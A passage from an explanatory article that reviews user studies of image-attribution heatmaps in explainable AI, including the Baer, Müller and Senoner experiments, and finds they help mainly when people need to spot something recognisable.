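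This is largely because the scores varied widely. Baer and colleagues chose group sizes expecting a standard deviation of 17 points, but with fully correct heatmaps it was 24. Two reasonable attribution methods could easily differ by about 15% in correctness, and it is still unknown whether people would benefit from the more correct one.

Correct heatmaps were also not enough for most people to describe the rule. Only 14 of the 51 who saw them mentioned local peaks or valleys. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule, since short answers about an abstract graph are hard to write and to mark. Others may have learned to match the highlighted shapes without realising what distinguished the classes. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, for example by saying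 that the AI focused on "the hot areas".

People were not good at judging their own understanding either. At 55% correctness, where participants' predictions were barely better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. Their ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their prediction accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly not at all otherwise. This is another reason not to treat high ratings, like those that PASTA predicts, as evidence of understanding.

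Baer and colleagues constructed the heatmaps themselves, without a real network or attribution method. This let them set correctness exactly, but their percentages measure how much a highlight overlaps with a known region and cannot be converted into deletion scores. Errors in real attributions also look different. Integrated gradients, for example, can produce speckled backgrounds. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the 55% heatmaps were useless or misleading.

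### Tasks where heatmaps helped

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. These figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. They also give every study equal weight, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

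Whether attributions helped people depended more on the task than on the attribution method. They helped most consistently when people had to detect that a network relied on something it shouldn't, as in the wolf-or-husky task. Heatmaps shown as feedback during training also helped people learn to tell similar categories apart. But heatmaps rarely helped people classify pictures, including doctors looking at medical images, and in one study they led doctors to see disease in healthy patients.

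Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found one of the largest benefits in a factory experiment, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They asked 48 Siemens workers to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. All the workers saw an AI system's quality score and a picture of a faultless board, and those in one of the two conditions also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and faultless boards, was 88.6% without the heatmap and 96.3% with it. Workers with heatmaps also overruled 96.9% of the system's mistakes, compared with 86.4% for the others, and took no longer to decide.

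In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Accuracy rose because radiologists accepted more of the system's correct answers. With heatmaps, they overruled 50.8% of its mistakes, compared with 57.7% without them, although Senoner and colleagues do not report whether that difference was significant. They found no difference in the share of lesions that radiologists detected.

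These are strong results because the participants were professionals doing realistic work, and the only difference between the groups was the heatmap. But the factory heatmaps marked where a board differed from a faultless one, so they showed workers where to look for a defect more than they explained a network's reasoning. None of the four founding methods produced them. The experiment also measured team accuracy, and a worker can confirm a missing component without understanding the system.

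In most of the tasks where heatmaps helped, people needed to find something they could recognise once they saw it. A factory worker can identify a missing component, and anyone can see that a highlighted area contains snow instead of a wolf. A chess experiment described in Müller's review also fits this pattern. One kind of heatmap helped experienced players choose moves, but two other kinds made them worse at it.

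How much a highlighted area helps also depends on what is in the picture. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people only the highest-scored parts of photographs. People could easily classify indoor scenes and landscapes, but not single objects, from the parts Grad-CAM selected. With XRAI, which scores whole regions, the pattern was reversed.

Showing people where to look is not always enough. Many of Baer and colleagues' participants failed to learn the rule from perfectly placed highlights. It helps even less when people already know where to look. In another study that Müller reviews, people estimated the age of faces with and without heatmaps, which Nguyen and colleagues identify as integrated gradients. The heatmaps did not improve their estimates. Most people know that wrinkles are a sign of age, but a heatmap that highlights them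 does not show how many years they add.
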